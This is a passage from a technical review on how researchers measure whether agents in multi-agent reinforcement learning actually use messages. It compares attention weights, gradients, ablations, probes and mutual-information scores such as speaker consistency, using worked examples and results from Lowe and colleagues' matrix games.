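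Later work also found faults in the reply. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) objects that requiring the second network to reproduce the original's predictions, including its mistakes, pushes it towards similar attention. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried the same procedure on question answering and sentence inference and could not get it to produce different weights.

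The more recent work relies on intervention. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers switched off attention heads, the parallel attention units of a transformer. The heads with the highest average weights were not necessarily the most important for the task, and some with low averages were essential for unusual inputs. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) tests language models directly by moving 16 to 24 per cent of the attention elsewhere and checking whether behaviour changes in the predicted direction.

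*When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026), a study of systems that detect fake speech, shows why such tests need to be repeated in each setting. The attention weights passed an intervention test in one condition (a correlation of 0.62, $p$ = 0.03) and failed it in another (−0.28, $p$ = 0.35), though the attention maps were numerically stable in both.

Part of the disagreement is about what "explanation" means. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), every measure of an explanation's faithfulness to a model assumes a particular reading of what the explanation claims. When a high attention weight is offered as an explanation of a listener's action, the claim is that the action depended on the message with that weight. The work on text gives no reason to assume this without testing it by intervention.

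Das and colleagues trained a version of TarMAC that averages the messages, so the test with equal weights can be applied there too. The table gives success rates in the game with coloured shapes.

| Setting | No messages | Averaged messages | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30×30 picture, all agents find red | 95.3% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| 50×50 picture, all agents find red | 83.6% | 89.5% | 89.5% |
| 50×50 picture, agents find red, red, green and blue | 69.1% | 82.4% | 85.8% |

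When all agents look for the same colour, attention does no better than averaging. Attention would plausibly help when the agents' goals differ, which is the setting of the episode with agents 2 and 4. But the gain there is 3.4 points, about as large as its standard error over five training runs. The messages as a whole seem to matter more than how the listener weights them.

### Gradients

A gradient measures how fast an output changes as one input changes, and it takes every layer into account. For action $a$ and message component $m_k$, the sensitivity is

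$$s_k(a) = \frac{\partial\, \pi(a \mid o,m)}{\partial m_k}\,.$$

The researcher chooses a situation, a message and an action $a$, and gets one number, $s_k(a)$, for each component $m_k$ of the message. If $s_k(a)$ is 0.2, raising $m_k$ by 0.01 raises the probability of the action by about 0.002. This measure is sensible for small changes to continuous messages such as TarMAC's value vectors.

A gradient describes the effect of a very small change in the message, but a listener that receives discrete symbols only ever sees (1, 0) or (0, 1). The gradient at (1, 0) describes what would happen at an input such as (1.01, 0), which is not a message. The listener with opposite columns from the discussion of message weights goes left with probability 0.88 after symbol 1 and 0.12 after symbol 2. At symbol 1, the sensitivities of this probability to the two message entries are 0.21 and −0.21. Switching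 to symbol 2 lowers the first entry by 1 and raises the second by 1, so the gradient predicts a change of −0.42, while the actual change is −0.76.

For the listener with equal columns, both sensitivities are about −0.07, yet switching symbols does not change the probability at all. The listener responds to whether a message is present, not to which symbol it contains. Only the difference between the two sensitivities shows this, since each one alone looks like a small influence.

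Saturation causes the opposite error. A unit is saturated when its output has levelled off, so that a small change in its input has almost no effect. If the output weights of the listener with opposite columns were ten times as large, it would go left almost always after symbol 1 and almost never after symbol 2. It would then depend on the symbol nearly as much as any listener could. Yet its sensitivities at either symbol would be about 0.00000004, because the probability is so close to 1 or 0. A ReLU unit whose sum is below zero also has a gradient of exactly zero, even if another symbol would switch it on.

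It also matters whether one holds the attention weights fixed when calculating the gradient, as Jain and Wallace did. In TarMAC, a key affects the listener only through the attention weights, so holding the weights fixed would give every key a sensitivity of zero.

With a small vocabulary, there is little reason to use gradients at all. One can put each symbol through the network in the same situation and compare the action probabilities directly, which in the smallest matrix game takes four calculations. With a long continuous message, a researcher may also want to know which components were responsible for the change. Integrated gradients is a method for this that averages the gradient along a straight line from one message $m$ to another, $m'$:

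$$\pi(a \mid o,m') - \pi(a \mid o,m) = \sum_k (m'_k - m_k)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial m_k}\big(o,\,m+t(m'-m)\big)\,dt .$$

For the listener with opposite columns, each of the two entries accounts for −0.38, for a total of −0.76. The total is exact, but the split between entries depends on how the network responds to blends of the two messages, and it may never have received such blends in training.

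Gradients can be useful as a quick check. Jain and Wallace found that they agreed better with the effect of deleting a word than attention weights did, with a Kendall's tau about 0.2 higher. A clearly nonzero gradient shows that the output depends on that input at that point, but a gradient near zero is poor evidence that the listener ignores the message.

### Switching hidden units off

Researchers can also intervene on the hidden units directly. In an ablation, they fix a unit's output at some value, rerun the listener on the same situations, and measure how its action probabilities or reward change. If the action no longer varies with the symbol, the unit appears to have been necessary for using the symbol.

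The fixed value is usually zero or the unit's average output. In the listener with opposite columns, unit 1 outputs 1.5 after symbol 1 and 0.5 after symbol 2, while unit 2 always outputs 1. The listener's probability of going left depends on four times the difference between the two outputs.

| | Probability of left, symbol 1 | Probability of left, symbol 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intact listener | 0.88 | 0.12 |
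| Unit 1 fixed at 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Unit 1 fixed at its average | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Unit 2 fixed at 0 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Unit 2 fixed at its average | 0.88 | 0.12 |

Fixing unit 1 at either value removes the effect of the symbol, but setting it to zero also makes the listener go right almost every time. Unit 2 contains no information about the symbol, but setting it to zero still cuts the symbol's effect from 0.76 to 0.12 by pushing the output towards saturation. Fixing each unit at its average gives the correct answer in both cases. A unit may also never be zero in normal play, so setting it to zero can put the network in a state that does not otherwise occur, as replacing a message with a zero vector does.

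Ablation can also miss a unit that matters. If two units both respond to the symbol and either is enough to determine the action, switching off one of them doesn't change the action. Most units in a trained listener probably respond to the payoffs as well as the message, so fixing their outputs removes both kinds of information. A cleaner test is to keep the situation the same and give the unit the value it would have had if the listener had received a different symbol. Any change in the action then comes from the part of the unit's activity that depends on the message.

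### The 2019 action-classifier probes

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some fact from the network's input or hidden units, without changing the network's own weights. If the probe predicts the fact well on new examples, the input or hidden units it was given contained information about that fact.

Lowe and colleagues used probes to find out why the agents in their matrix game made so little use of messages. The messages carried some information about the speaker's next action, if only because the same hidden layers produced both. That information should help the listener, so it was odd that the listener's action hardly changed with the message.

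They trained probes to predict the other agent's action in the current round, in games with 2×2, 4×4 and 8×8 payoff tables. One set of two-layer probes took the listener's input. A second set took the last hidden layer of the listener's policy network and was linear, so each prediction depended on a weighted sum of the hidden values. For each set, they compared probes that could use the other agent's message with probes that could not.

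Leaving out the message did not significantly reduce accuracy, either from the input or from the hidden layer. Lowe and colleagues concluded that the message was redundant with the payoffs, which both agents can see.

A message can be informative by itself and still be redundant. Suppose that one can guess an action correctly 50 per cent of the time with no information, 70 per cent from the message, 90 per cent from the payoffs and 90 per cent from both. If the message adds nothing at all, then

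$$H(A \mid R) - H(A \mid R,M) = 0 ,$$

where $A$ is the other agent's action, $R$ the payoffs and $M$ the message. The two terms are the uncertainty about the action that remains once one knows the payoffs, without and with the message.

The probes only approximate this comparison. Accuracy depends only on which action is most likely, so it would not change if a message raised that action's probability from 0.6 to 0.8. A larger probe might also have learned a way to combine the message with the payoffs that a two-layer network did not. The hidden-layer result is harder to interpret than the input result, because hidden units mix the message with the payoffs, and Lowe and colleagues do not explain how they kept the message out.

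Redundancy also doesn't prove that the listener ignored the messages. Reading a symbol is easier than working out the other agent's best move from eight payoffs, so a network could have learned to rely on the symbol as a shortcut. But changing the message in a fixed game barely changed the listener's action, which is evidence that it didn't. The probes add a likely reason, which is that a listener that can already predict its partner from the payoffs has little to gain from learning what the symbols mean.

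### Information that is readable but not used

A probe has its own weights, and the listener may combine the hidden values differently. One of the invented listeners in the discussion of message weights has the hidden values (3, 3) after symbol 1 and (1, 1) after symbol 2. Its output layer subtracts one value from the other and gets 0 for both symbols. A probe that adds the two values gets 6 or 2 and identifies the symbol every time.

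A probe can succeed even if the listener has learned nothing. A layer of random weights usually gives different hidden values for different symbols, and a probe can learn to tell them apart. A researcher should therefore run the same probe on the untrained network. The problem applies equally to language models, where researchers decode facts from latent messages.

A control task tests how much of a probe's accuracy could come from the probe memorising labels. Suppose a speaker has 100 symbols for objects of four colours, and a probe predicts the colour from the listener's hidden units with 90 per cent accuracy. The researcher assigns one of the four colours to each symbol at random, keeps that assignment fixed, and trains the same kind of probe to predict the random colours. If the new probe reaches 88 per cent, the first result is weak evidence that the hidden units group the symbols by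 colour, because the probe can evidently recognise individual symbols and memorise a label for each. If it reaches only 30 per cent, the hidden units probably group the symbols by colour.

Even then, the listener may not use the colour to choose its action. To test this, one can remove the information from the hidden units and run the rest of the network again. For a linear probe with a weight vector $w$ of length 1, the simplest removal is

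$$h' = h - \big(w \cdot (h - \bar h)\big)\,w ,$$

where $\bar h$ is the average of the hidden values. This replaces the part of $h$ that the probe reads with its average and leaves the rest alone. The table applies it to the listener whose output ignores the symbol and to the listener with opposite columns.

| | Output ignores the symbol | Opposite columns |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden values, symbols 1 and 2 | (3, 3) and (1, 1) | (1.5, 1) and (0.5, 1) |
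| Hidden values after removal | (2, 2) and (2, 2) | (1, 1) and (1, 1) |
| Probability of left before removal | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.88 and 0.12 |
| Probability of left after removal | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 and 0.50 |

Before the removal, a probe could decode the symbol perfectly from either listener. The removal changed the behavior of only the listener with opposite columns, so only that listener was using the information the probe decoded.

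In a larger network, several combinations of hidden units may carry the same information. The researcher then has to train a new probe after each removal and keep going until no probe does better than chance. Each removal may also damage something else, so it helps to compare the effect with that of removing the same number of random directions.

This damage would be hard to avoid in the matrix game, because the hidden values that predict the other agent's action come largely from the payoffs. Removing them would probably change the listener's behaviour even if it had never received a message. A test for listening in that game would have to remove only the part of the hidden values that changes with the symbol when the payoffs stay the same.

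## Measuring the information between messages and actions

A researcher can measure the information between messages and actions from a record of what the agents sent and did, without the access to the network that inspecting weights or hidden units requires. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) introduced two such scores in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, while training agents to influence one another. Speaker consistency relates an agent's messages to its own next actions, and instantaneous coordination relates those messages to another agent's next actions.

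Both scores are easy to calculate, but they show only which messages and actions occurred together. A listener can therefore score zero even if it uses every message, or get the highest possible score even if it ignores them all.

### From a record of games to a table

Lowe and colleagues calculate both scores by counting:

1. Make a grid of zeros with one row for each symbol and one column for each action.
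2. Let the trained agents play a game with new payoffs, and add 1 to the cell for the symbol an agent sent and the action that followed.
3. Repeat this for many games, then divide every count by the number of games.

The result is an estimate of the joint probability $p(m,a)$ of each pair. Summing a row gives the probability of a symbol, $p(m)$, and summing a column gives the probability of an action, $p(a)$.

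Colouring each cell by its probability turns the table into a heat map, in which it is easy to mistake a common action for a signal. If an agent goes left in 90 per cent of games whichever symbol it sent, the left column is dark and the right one pale, but the symbol gives no information about the action. The symbol is informative only if the proportions differ between rows. Lowe and colleagues plotted the policies of two agents in the smallest matrix game, averaged over 1,000 test games, and the plot clearly showed that agent 2 signalled its next action.

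The formulas for the two scores differ only in whose action they count. For a message $m_1$ from agent 1,

$$\mathrm{SC}_1 = \sum_{m_1,a_1} p(m_1,a_1)\,\ln\frac{p(m_1,a_1)}{p(m_1)\,p(a_1)}\,, \qquad \mathrm{IC}_1 = \sum_{m_1,a_2} p(m_1,a_2)\,\ln\frac{p(m_1,a_2)}{p(m_1)\,p(a_2)}\,.$$

Speaker consistency (SC) is the mutual information between agent 1's message and its own action $a_1$. Instantaneous coordination (IC) is the same measure with agent 2's action $a_2$ in place of $a_1$. The table shows invented counts for calculating both scores from the same 1,000 games.

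| | Speaker goes left | Speaker goes right | Listener goes left | Listener goes right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol 1 | 400 | 100 | 260 | 240 |
| Symbol 2 | 100 | 400 | 240 | 260 |

The speaker's joint probabilities are 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, as in the earlier example of mutual information, so its speaker consistency is 0.193 nats. The listener's probabilities are 0.26 and 0.24, so its instantaneous coordination is only 0.0008 nats.

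Neither score can exceed the entropy of the messages or the entropy of the actions. With two actions, the maximum is $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats, so this speaker's symbols remove 28 per cent of the maximum possible uncertainty about its action. Lowe and colleagues measured speaker consistencies of 0.187, 0.476 and 0.541 nats in matrix games with two, four and eight actions. These are 27, 34 and 26 per cent of the respective maximums, so the largest game has the highest score but the lowest percentage. None of these values is evidence of listening, since the speakers scored about the same when scrambled messages replaced theirs during training.

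A score can also be zero because an agent always takes the same action, which leaves no uncertainty about the action for a message to reduce. When Lowe and colleagues kept the payoffs the same in every round, most agents settled on a single action, and speaker consistency was 0.000 in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### The original scores

Jaques and colleagues calculate speaker consistency differently. For each symbol, they divide the entropy of the speaker's actions after that symbol by the maximum entropy and subtract the result from 1. They do the same for the entropy of the symbols given each action. They then average the first set of values over symbols and the second over actions, and take the mean of the two averages, which gives a score between 0 and 1. The speaker in the table above gets 0.28.

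The two versions can give different results. Suppose a speaker with four symbols always sends 1 or 2 before going left and 3 or 4 before going right, choosing evenly within each pair. The symbol completely determines the action, so the mutual information is at its maximum. But each action could go with either of two symbols, so the normalised score is only 0.75. The normalised version measures how close the speaker comes to a one-to-one code, which a listener doesn't need. It also gives every symbol the same weight, however rare it is. A symbol sent only once has an action entropy of 0 and counts as perfectly consistent.

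To measure instantaneous coordination, Jaques and colleagues calculate the mutual information between one agent's symbol and another agent's action at the next time step. They also calculate it between one agent's action and another's next action, because agents can coordinate by watching each other. They average each score over all time steps, then take the highest value for any two agents. They point out that these scores cannot capture a message that needs several symbols before it affects anyone. The baseline should also be a maximum, because five agents form 20 ordered pairs and the largest of 20 chance scores is higher than a typical one.

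### Following the scores over training

To follow a score over training, researchers calculate a new table for each block of games. Lowe and colleagues did this for speaker consistency and plotted the scores alongside those of agents that sent random symbols.

The length of the block matters because agents can change their code. Suppose a speaker uses the code from the table for 500 games, then swaps the meanings of its two symbols for the next 500. Each half gives 0.193 nats, but in the combined table every cell is 0.25 and the score is 0. Short blocks avoid this, but they increase the part of the score that is due to chance.

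### How high unrelated messages score

Mutual information calculated from counts is too high on average. Even if messages and actions are unrelated, the counts almost never match the expected proportions exactly. Mutual information cannot be negative, so these chance differences can only raise the score.

*Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) derives the size of the error from three entropies. Mutual information can be written as

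$$I(M;A) = H(M) + H(A) - H(M,A),$$

where the last term is the entropy of the pairs. An entropy estimated from $n$ games is too low by about $(c-1)/(2n)$, where $c$ is the number of categories. With $K$ symbols and $L$ actions there are $KL$ pairs, and the error in the mutual information is

$$-\frac{K-1}{2n} - \frac{L-1}{2n} + \frac{KL-1}{2n} = \frac{(K-1)(L-1)}{2n}.$$

The invented listener's score of 0.0008 is only slightly above the 0.0005 that this formula gives for two symbols, two actions and 1,000 games. If the listener's actions were unrelated to the symbols, a score at least that high would occur about one time in five.

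Lowe and colleagues report speaker consistency for agents that sent random symbols, which makes it possible to check the formula against their results.

| Table size | Actions | Symbols | Expected by chance in 1,000 games | Reported for random messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 2 | 4 | 0.0015 | 0.001 |
| 4×4 | 4 | 6 | 0.0075 | 0.008 |
| 8×8 | 8 | 10 | 0.0315 | 0.016 |

The first two values match the formula to within the reported standard error of 0.001. The third is about half of what the formula gives.

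The reason may be that the agents rarely or never chose some of the eight actions, though this is a guess. *Describing complex cells in primary visual cortex*, a study of neurons in the visual system, points out that the bias depends on how many cells of the table receive counts. If the agents used only four or five actions, the formula would give 0.0135 or 0.018 nats. The number of games is probably not the reason. An estimate of the random messages' entropy from 1,000 games should fall slightly below its true value, to 1.385, 1.789 and 2.298 nats for the three sizes, and the reported entropies are 1.386, 1.789 and 2.298.

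For the trained agents in the matrix game, the bias is small compared with the scores, but it would not be small with fewer games. With 100 games, the formula gives a bias of 0.315 nats for the largest version, more than half of the 0.541 nats that Lowe and colleagues measured. Longer messages increase the bias further. Five symbols, each from a vocabulary of ten, make 100,000 possible messages. If a speaker picks among them at random for 1,000 games, it sends nearly every message it uses only once. Each message then appears to predict its action perfectly, and the score is close to the full entropy of the actions.

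One way to correct the bias is to subtract the formula's value from the score, and *Ranking by Dependence* (2012) gives a similar correction. Another is to shuffle the data, as *Bursting Neurons in the Hippocampal Formation Encode Features of LFP Rhythms* does when measuring how much a nerve cell's bursts reveal about brain rhythms. It shuffles the burst labels 100 times, takes the average shuffled score as the bias, and counts a cell as informative only if its real score is higher than all the shuffled ones. For a listener, one would shuffle the actions across games while keeping the messages in place. This has the advantage of accounting for unused actions, but it tests only whether messages and actions are related, which they may be even if the agent isn't listening.

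### Scoring zero while using every message

Instantaneous coordination pools all situations into one table, which can completely hide a listener's response. In an invented example, the situation $s$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the listener sees it. The speaker sends a message $m$, which is also 0 or 1 with equal probability and is independent of $s$. The listener plays $m$ XOR $s$, which is 0 if the two are the same and 1 if they differ.

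When the situation $s$ is 0, the listener copies the symbol, and when $s$ is 1, it does the opposite. Changing the symbol therefore always changes the listener's action. But over many games each symbol accompanies each action equally often, so all four cells of the table are 0.25 and the pooled information is 0. Separate tables for the two situations would each give $\ln 2$, the maximum.

Lowe and colleagues describe the same problem in the smallest matrix game. Agent 1 always announces its action truthfully, and agent 2 plays the best response. The payoffs are random, so the best response to a given announcement is action 1 in half the games and action 2 in the other half. Agent 2's instantaneous coordination is therefore 0 on average, even though it uses the announcements to choose its actions.

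Pooling situations also lowers the measured information when the listener uses the message only occasionally. Suppose a listener copies the symbol in one situation out of ten and otherwise ignores it, choosing either action with equal probability. The average information within situations is 0.069 nats. In the pooled table, the action matches the symbol 55 per cent of the time, which gives only 0.005 nats.

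Trained agents can develop messages whose meaning depends on the situation. In *Context-dependent communication under environmental constraints*, Główka, Zubek and Raczaszek-Leonardi (2023) had a sender indicate one of three objects drawn at random from nine, and penalised the agents for using a large vocabulary. With the stronger penalty, senders that could see all three objects mostly used four signals. In one run, the same signal stood for red circles, yellow squares and sometimes other objects. In the settings where signals became ambiguous, someone who knew only the signal could name the target at most 49 to 78 per cent of the time, depending on the setting. The receivers were right more than 88 per cent of the time because they could choose only among the objects present.

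Główka and colleagues account for context with the measure $I(R;C,\sigma) - I(R;\sigma)$, where $R$ is the receiver's choice, $C$ the context and $\sigma$ the signal. This is the information the context adds about the receiver's choice once the signal is known. To study listening, one would subtract $I(R;C)$ instead, to get what the signal adds once the context is known.

### Scoring the maximum while ignoring every message

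In a second invented game, both agents see $s$. The speaker sends $m = s$, and the listener plays $a = s$ without reading the message. Half of the games give the pair (0, 0) and the other half (1, 1). The pooled information is $\ln 2$, the highest possible value for two actions, even though changing the message would never change the listener's action.

This contradicts Lowe and colleagues' 2019 summary of the measures, which marks instantaneous coordination as sufficient but not necessary for positive listening. Their own example shows that it is not necessary, but the second game shows that it is not sufficient either. Lazaridou and Baroni also list it as a measure of positive listening, though they describe what it quantifies as a correlation. Elsewhere in their paper, Lowe and colleagues warn that listening is difficult to detect from observed behaviour without intervention, as the second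 game illustrates.

The same can happen in the matrix game, because both agents see the payoffs, which may determine agent 1's symbol as well as agent 2's action.

An inequality shows how far shared information could account for a score. Let $S$ stand for everything the listener observes apart from the message. Then

$$I(M;A) \le I(M;S) + I(M;A \mid S).$$

The first term on the right is the information that the message shares with the listener's other observations. The second is the information between message and action within each situation, and it can be above zero only if the listener's policy responds to the message. If the message is unrelated to anything else the listener observes, the first term is 0. Any pooled information beyond the sampling bias is then evidence of listening, so instantaneous coordination is enough to detect it. In the second game, however, $I(M;S)$ is $\ln 2$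 and can account for the whole score.

This suggests measuring the second term directly by making a separate table for each situation. That works for the XOR listener, but not when the situation determines the message. The table compares the previous two listeners with a third, which receives $m = s$ and copies the message.

| Speaker sends | Listener plays | Pooled information | Information within situations | Effect of changing the message |
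|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random symbol | $m$ XOR $s$ | 0 | 0.693 | Action always changes |
| $s$ | $s$ | 0.693 | 0 | Action never changes |
| $s$ | $m$ | 0.693 | 0 | Action always changes |

The second and third listeners produce the same record of games. Each situation in it has only one message and one action, so no statistic calculated from the record can distinguish a listener that relies entirely on the message from one that never reads it.

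A speaker's mistakes help distinguish the listener that copies $m$ from the one that copies $s$. If the speaker sends the wrong symbol in 5 per cent of games, the information within situations rises to 0.199 nats for the listener that copies $m$ and stays at 0 for the one that copies $s$. Agents trained by reinforcement learning often choose with some randomness, so a record may contain such mistakes, but it may not contain many, particularly late in training.

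Separate tables also need far more data. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) shows that count-based estimates of mutual information within situations are also biased upwards. Adding up the biases of the separate tables gives the earlier formula multiplied by the number of situations. If one sorted 1,000 games of the smallest matrix game into 20 kinds of payoff table, unrelated messages would score about 0.03 instead of 0.0015. Without sorting, the method fails because exact payoffs almost never repeat. Each situation's table then holds a single count, which always gives a mutual information of 0. The solution is to intervene by replacing the message while keeping the situation the same.

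### Context independence and message entropy

Two other common scores leave out the listener altogether. Context independence measures whether a speaker has one symbol for each concept, such as a colour or a number. Bogin, Geva and Berant (2018), in *Emergence of Communication in an Interactive World with Consistent Speakers*, proposed it for a game on a 5×5 grid in which the speaker knows the task, for example to collect two yellow blocks, and the listener has to carry it out. For each concept $c$ they find the symbol $v^c$ that points to it most strongly, and then calculate

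$$\mathrm{CI} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c} p(v^c \mid c)\; p(c \mid v^c),$$

where $|C|$ is the number of concepts. They estimate the probabilities from 1,000 episodes with a method from machine translation that aligns the words of two languages. If symbol 8 only ever means blue, but the speaker uses it for blue just two-thirds of the time, blue contributes 0.67. A perfect one-to-one code scores 1.

Bogin and colleagues' own results show that a listener can use messages with low context independence. They gave one listener a speaker with a fixed code, in which each task had its own random sequence of symbols. The listener could not see the goal but completed practically every task with up to eight colours and three numbers, so it must have used the messages. The code had no separate symbols for colours and numbers, and its context independence was only 0.09 to 0.17, compared with 0.01 to 0.03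 for a speaker that chose its symbols at random. A high score doesn't establish listening either, because context independence is calculated only from tasks and messages and would be the same if nobody received the messages.

Message entropy measures how varied a speaker's symbols are, usually for a given input. The review *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023) treats low entropy as a sign of some kind of communication protocol, because the speaker uses the same message for the same input. Lowe and colleagues object that a speaker also has low entropy if it sends the same symbol whatever it sees. In their matrix game, the trained agents' message entropies were 1.116, 0.934 and 0.855 nats, well below those of random symbols, but the message affected almost none of the other agent's actions.

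Entropy also depends on whether one calculates it for each input or over all games together. A speaker that uses a different symbol for each of ten equally common situations has an entropy of 0 for any one input. Over all games, its entropy is 2.303 nats, the same as that of a speaker picking among the ten symbols at random.

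## Messages that carry information nobody uses

When Lowe and colleagues trained agents on the matrix game with new payoffs each round, the speakers appeared to announce their next actions. Speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's symbol and its own next action, averaged 0.202, 0.510 and 0.541 nats in the 2×2, 4×4 and 8×8 games over the last 10,000 games of training. Random symbols scored 0.016 or less. Context independence was also higher than for random symbols, at 0.408 against 0.137 in the 2×2 game and 0.182 against 0.021 in the 8×8 game.

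Lowe and colleagues ran experiments that refuted a natural explanation they had proposed themselves, that the agents learned to announce their actions because the changing payoffs made those actions hard to predict otherwise.

### Scrambled messages, untrained outputs and separate networks

Lowe and colleagues retrained the agents under three altered conditions. The table gives speaker consistency and average reward for each condition, averaged over ten training runs.

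| Training condition | Consistency 2×2 | 4×4 | 8×8 | Reward 2×2 | 4×4 | 8×8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 | 1.43 | 1.63 | 1.12 |
| Scrambled messages | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.13 |
| Message output untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 | 1.39 | 1.65 | 1.07 |
| Separate networks | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 | 1.41 | 1.58 | 1.12 |

Lowe and colleagues scrambled the messages by replacing each symbol with a random one before either agent saw it, but still calculated the score from the symbol the speaker had chosen. That symbol could not affect anyone's action or reward, so the speaker had nothing to gain by making it informative, yet the scores were indistinguishable from the normal ones. Helping a listener therefore cannot explain why the messages were informative. In the normal game, the speaker can also read its own symbol back and act on it, but that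 cannot be the explanation here because the speaker too saw only the random replacement.

When messages are scrambled, REINFORCE still adjusts the message weights according to the reward, even though the symbol did not affect the reward. These adjustments should average out to zero, but they are noisy. Lowe and colleagues therefore removed the reward term for messages from the training objective, and the scores again stayed within the noise of the normal ones. So the speaker did not need to learn to signal. The objective as they write it also includes a small bonus for varied messages, with its own coefficient, so the message weights may still have moved a little. But that bonus pushes messages towards randomness and would lower the score if it had any effect.

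The network's design did matter. When Lowe and colleagues gave each agent separate networks for acting and sending messages, with no shared weights, most of the consistency vanished. They write that it disappeared completely, but in the 4×4 game the score was still 0.124, about a quarter of its normal value, with a standard error of 0.011. Both networks take the same payoffs as input, which could create some dependence between messages and actions even without shared layers. Alternatively, these speakers may have learned to signal slightly. Scrambling the messages of agents with separate networks would help to decide between these explanations, but Lowe and colleagues do not report that combination.

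The rewards hardly differ between normal and scrambled messages. In the smallest game, given the errors on the two figures, messages could have added at most about 0.12 to the reward. This comparison also avoids the problem of extra capacity, since the agents with scrambled messages have the same inputs and number of weights as the others.

Equal rewards still leave open one use of the channel. Both agents see the same random replacement, so they could treat it as a public signal, as drivers treat a traffic light, and reach what game theorists call a correlated equilibrium. Lowe and colleagues rule this out because speaker consistency was close to zero for agents that sent random symbols. That check seems weak because it pools games with random payoffs. A signal such as "we both play the cell that agent 1 prefers" calls for different actions in different games, so pooling would hide it. Better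 evidence is that changing the message in a fixed game barely changed the other agent's action.

### Why the symbol follows the action

In the usual design, the last hidden layer feeds both the action output and the message output. Each output multiplies the hidden values by its own weights and turns the sums into probabilities. A linear output like this can separate two groups of situations only if a flat boundary divides their hidden values. Training for reward therefore pushes the earlier layers to separate the hidden values of situations that call for different actions. The message output receives the same hidden values, so almost any set of weights will make the messages depend partly on which action the situation calls for.

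Take two actions and two symbols. Write $h_L$ and $h_R$ for the average hidden values before the agent goes left and right, and $u$ for the weights of symbol 1 minus those of symbol 2. The log-odds of sending symbol 1 then differ between the two groups by

$$u \cdot (h_L - h_R).$$

This difference is zero only if $u$ is exactly perpendicular to the line between the groups. If the entries of $u$ are random, with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, the squared difference averages $\sigma^2 \lVert h_L - h_R \rVert^2$. As training for reward moves the groups farther apart, an untrained message output will tend to follow the action more closely.

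Suppose a network has two hidden units, with values (3, 1) before the agent goes left and (1, 3) before it goes right. Suppose also that the message weights $u$ happen to be (0.9, −0.2) and the message output has no bias. The log-odds of symbol 1 are then 2.5 before left and 0.3 before right, so the agent sends symbol 1 in 92 per cent of left rounds and 57 per cent of right rounds. If it goes each way half the time, its speaker consistency is 0.088 nats, although nothing has trained the message weights.

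Lowe and colleagues looked for this sorting with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. They recorded the last hidden layer in 100 random 2×2 games and plotted the values along the three main directions. The points separate by the agent's action in the shared network, but not in the last layer of a separate message network. A plot of 100 points does not measure how strong the separation is. The result from the untrained message output is more convincing, because that output carried information about the action without being trained to.

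The explanation also depends on timing. An agent sends its symbol before the exchange is complete and acts after it, so the symbol can match the action by accident only if the hidden values already indicate that action when the agent sends the symbol. This is plausible when the payoffs determine the action. If the action depended on the partner's reply, the symbol sent beforehand could not match it so well.

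### Repeated games and fixed payoffs

Agents that meet repeatedly have more reason to attend to messages, because they can learn whether a partner does what it announces. Lowe and colleagues tested this by adding the actions and messages of the previous five rounds to each agent's input. They also switched to A2C, a training method related to REINFORCE, and credited each choice with the rewards of several rounds rather than one. They kept the payoffs random and measured speaker consistency.

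| Training condition | 2×2 | 4×4 | 8×8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.169 | 0.130 | 0.269 |
| Scrambled messages | 0.195 | 0.127 | 0.208 |
| Separate networks | 0.016 | 0.019 | 0.000 |

Scrambling again made no clear difference, and separate networks removed nearly all of the consistency, this time in the 4×4 game as well.

When the payoffs stayed the same in every round, signalling did not arise. One of the games was Battle of the Sexes, in which two agents want to meet but prefer different places. They get 2 and 1 at one place, 1 and 2 at the other, and nothing if they miss each other. A message could help a great deal, but speaker consistency was 0.000. The average reward was 1.5, and the error that Lowe and colleagues report matches an agent earning 2 in five of the ten runs and 1 in the other five. Each pair had apparently settled on one place. In Matching Pennies, where one agent's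 gain is the other's loss, the agents cycled between actions and consistency was 0.011. For random payoff tables of three sizes, with 20 tables of each size, consistency averaged 0.000, 0.001 and 0.015.

These results fit the shared-layer explanation, since an agent that always takes the same action doesn't need its hidden layer to distinguish between actions. But there is another possible explanation, which is that agents facing the same payoffs every round can adapt to each other directly and have little need for messages.

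Lowe and colleagues saw similar behaviour whether both agents spoke at once or only one did. They conjecture that this can happen wherever the same layers feed both the action and message outputs, which is a common design in reinforcement learning. They do not claim that it happens often; they wanted to show that a measure of signalling can be high for reasons unrelated to communication.

### Why the listener does not pick up the information

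According to the action-classifier probes, the messages added little to what the payoffs already revealed about the other agent's action.

An argument by Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, suggests that a listener may ignore a message even when it adds information. They start from a speaker that sends random symbols and a listener that ignores them. If one action is clearly best without communication, the listener should keep ignoring symbols that are close to random, even though the slightest use of the channel by one agent would seem to give the other something to learn from.

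Suppose a listener is 90 per cent sure, from the payoffs alone, that its partner will take action 1, and that it gains equally from matching either action. It then receives a symbol that, given those payoffs, is four times as likely before action 2 as before action 1. The odds in favour of action 1 fall from 9:1 to 9:4, or a 69 per cent probability. The listener's best action is still to match action 1, so it cannot learn from reward to respond to the symbol, and the speaker gains nothing by making the symbol more reliable.

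Researchers often add a bonus for varied messages to encourage exploration, but this makes things worse by keeping the speaker's messages close to random. Lowe and colleagues used such a bonus. Eccles and colleagues report that, in their experience, agents often fail to use the channel at all, but can reach at least a locally good protocol once they begin to use it meaningfully.

### Other games and other agents

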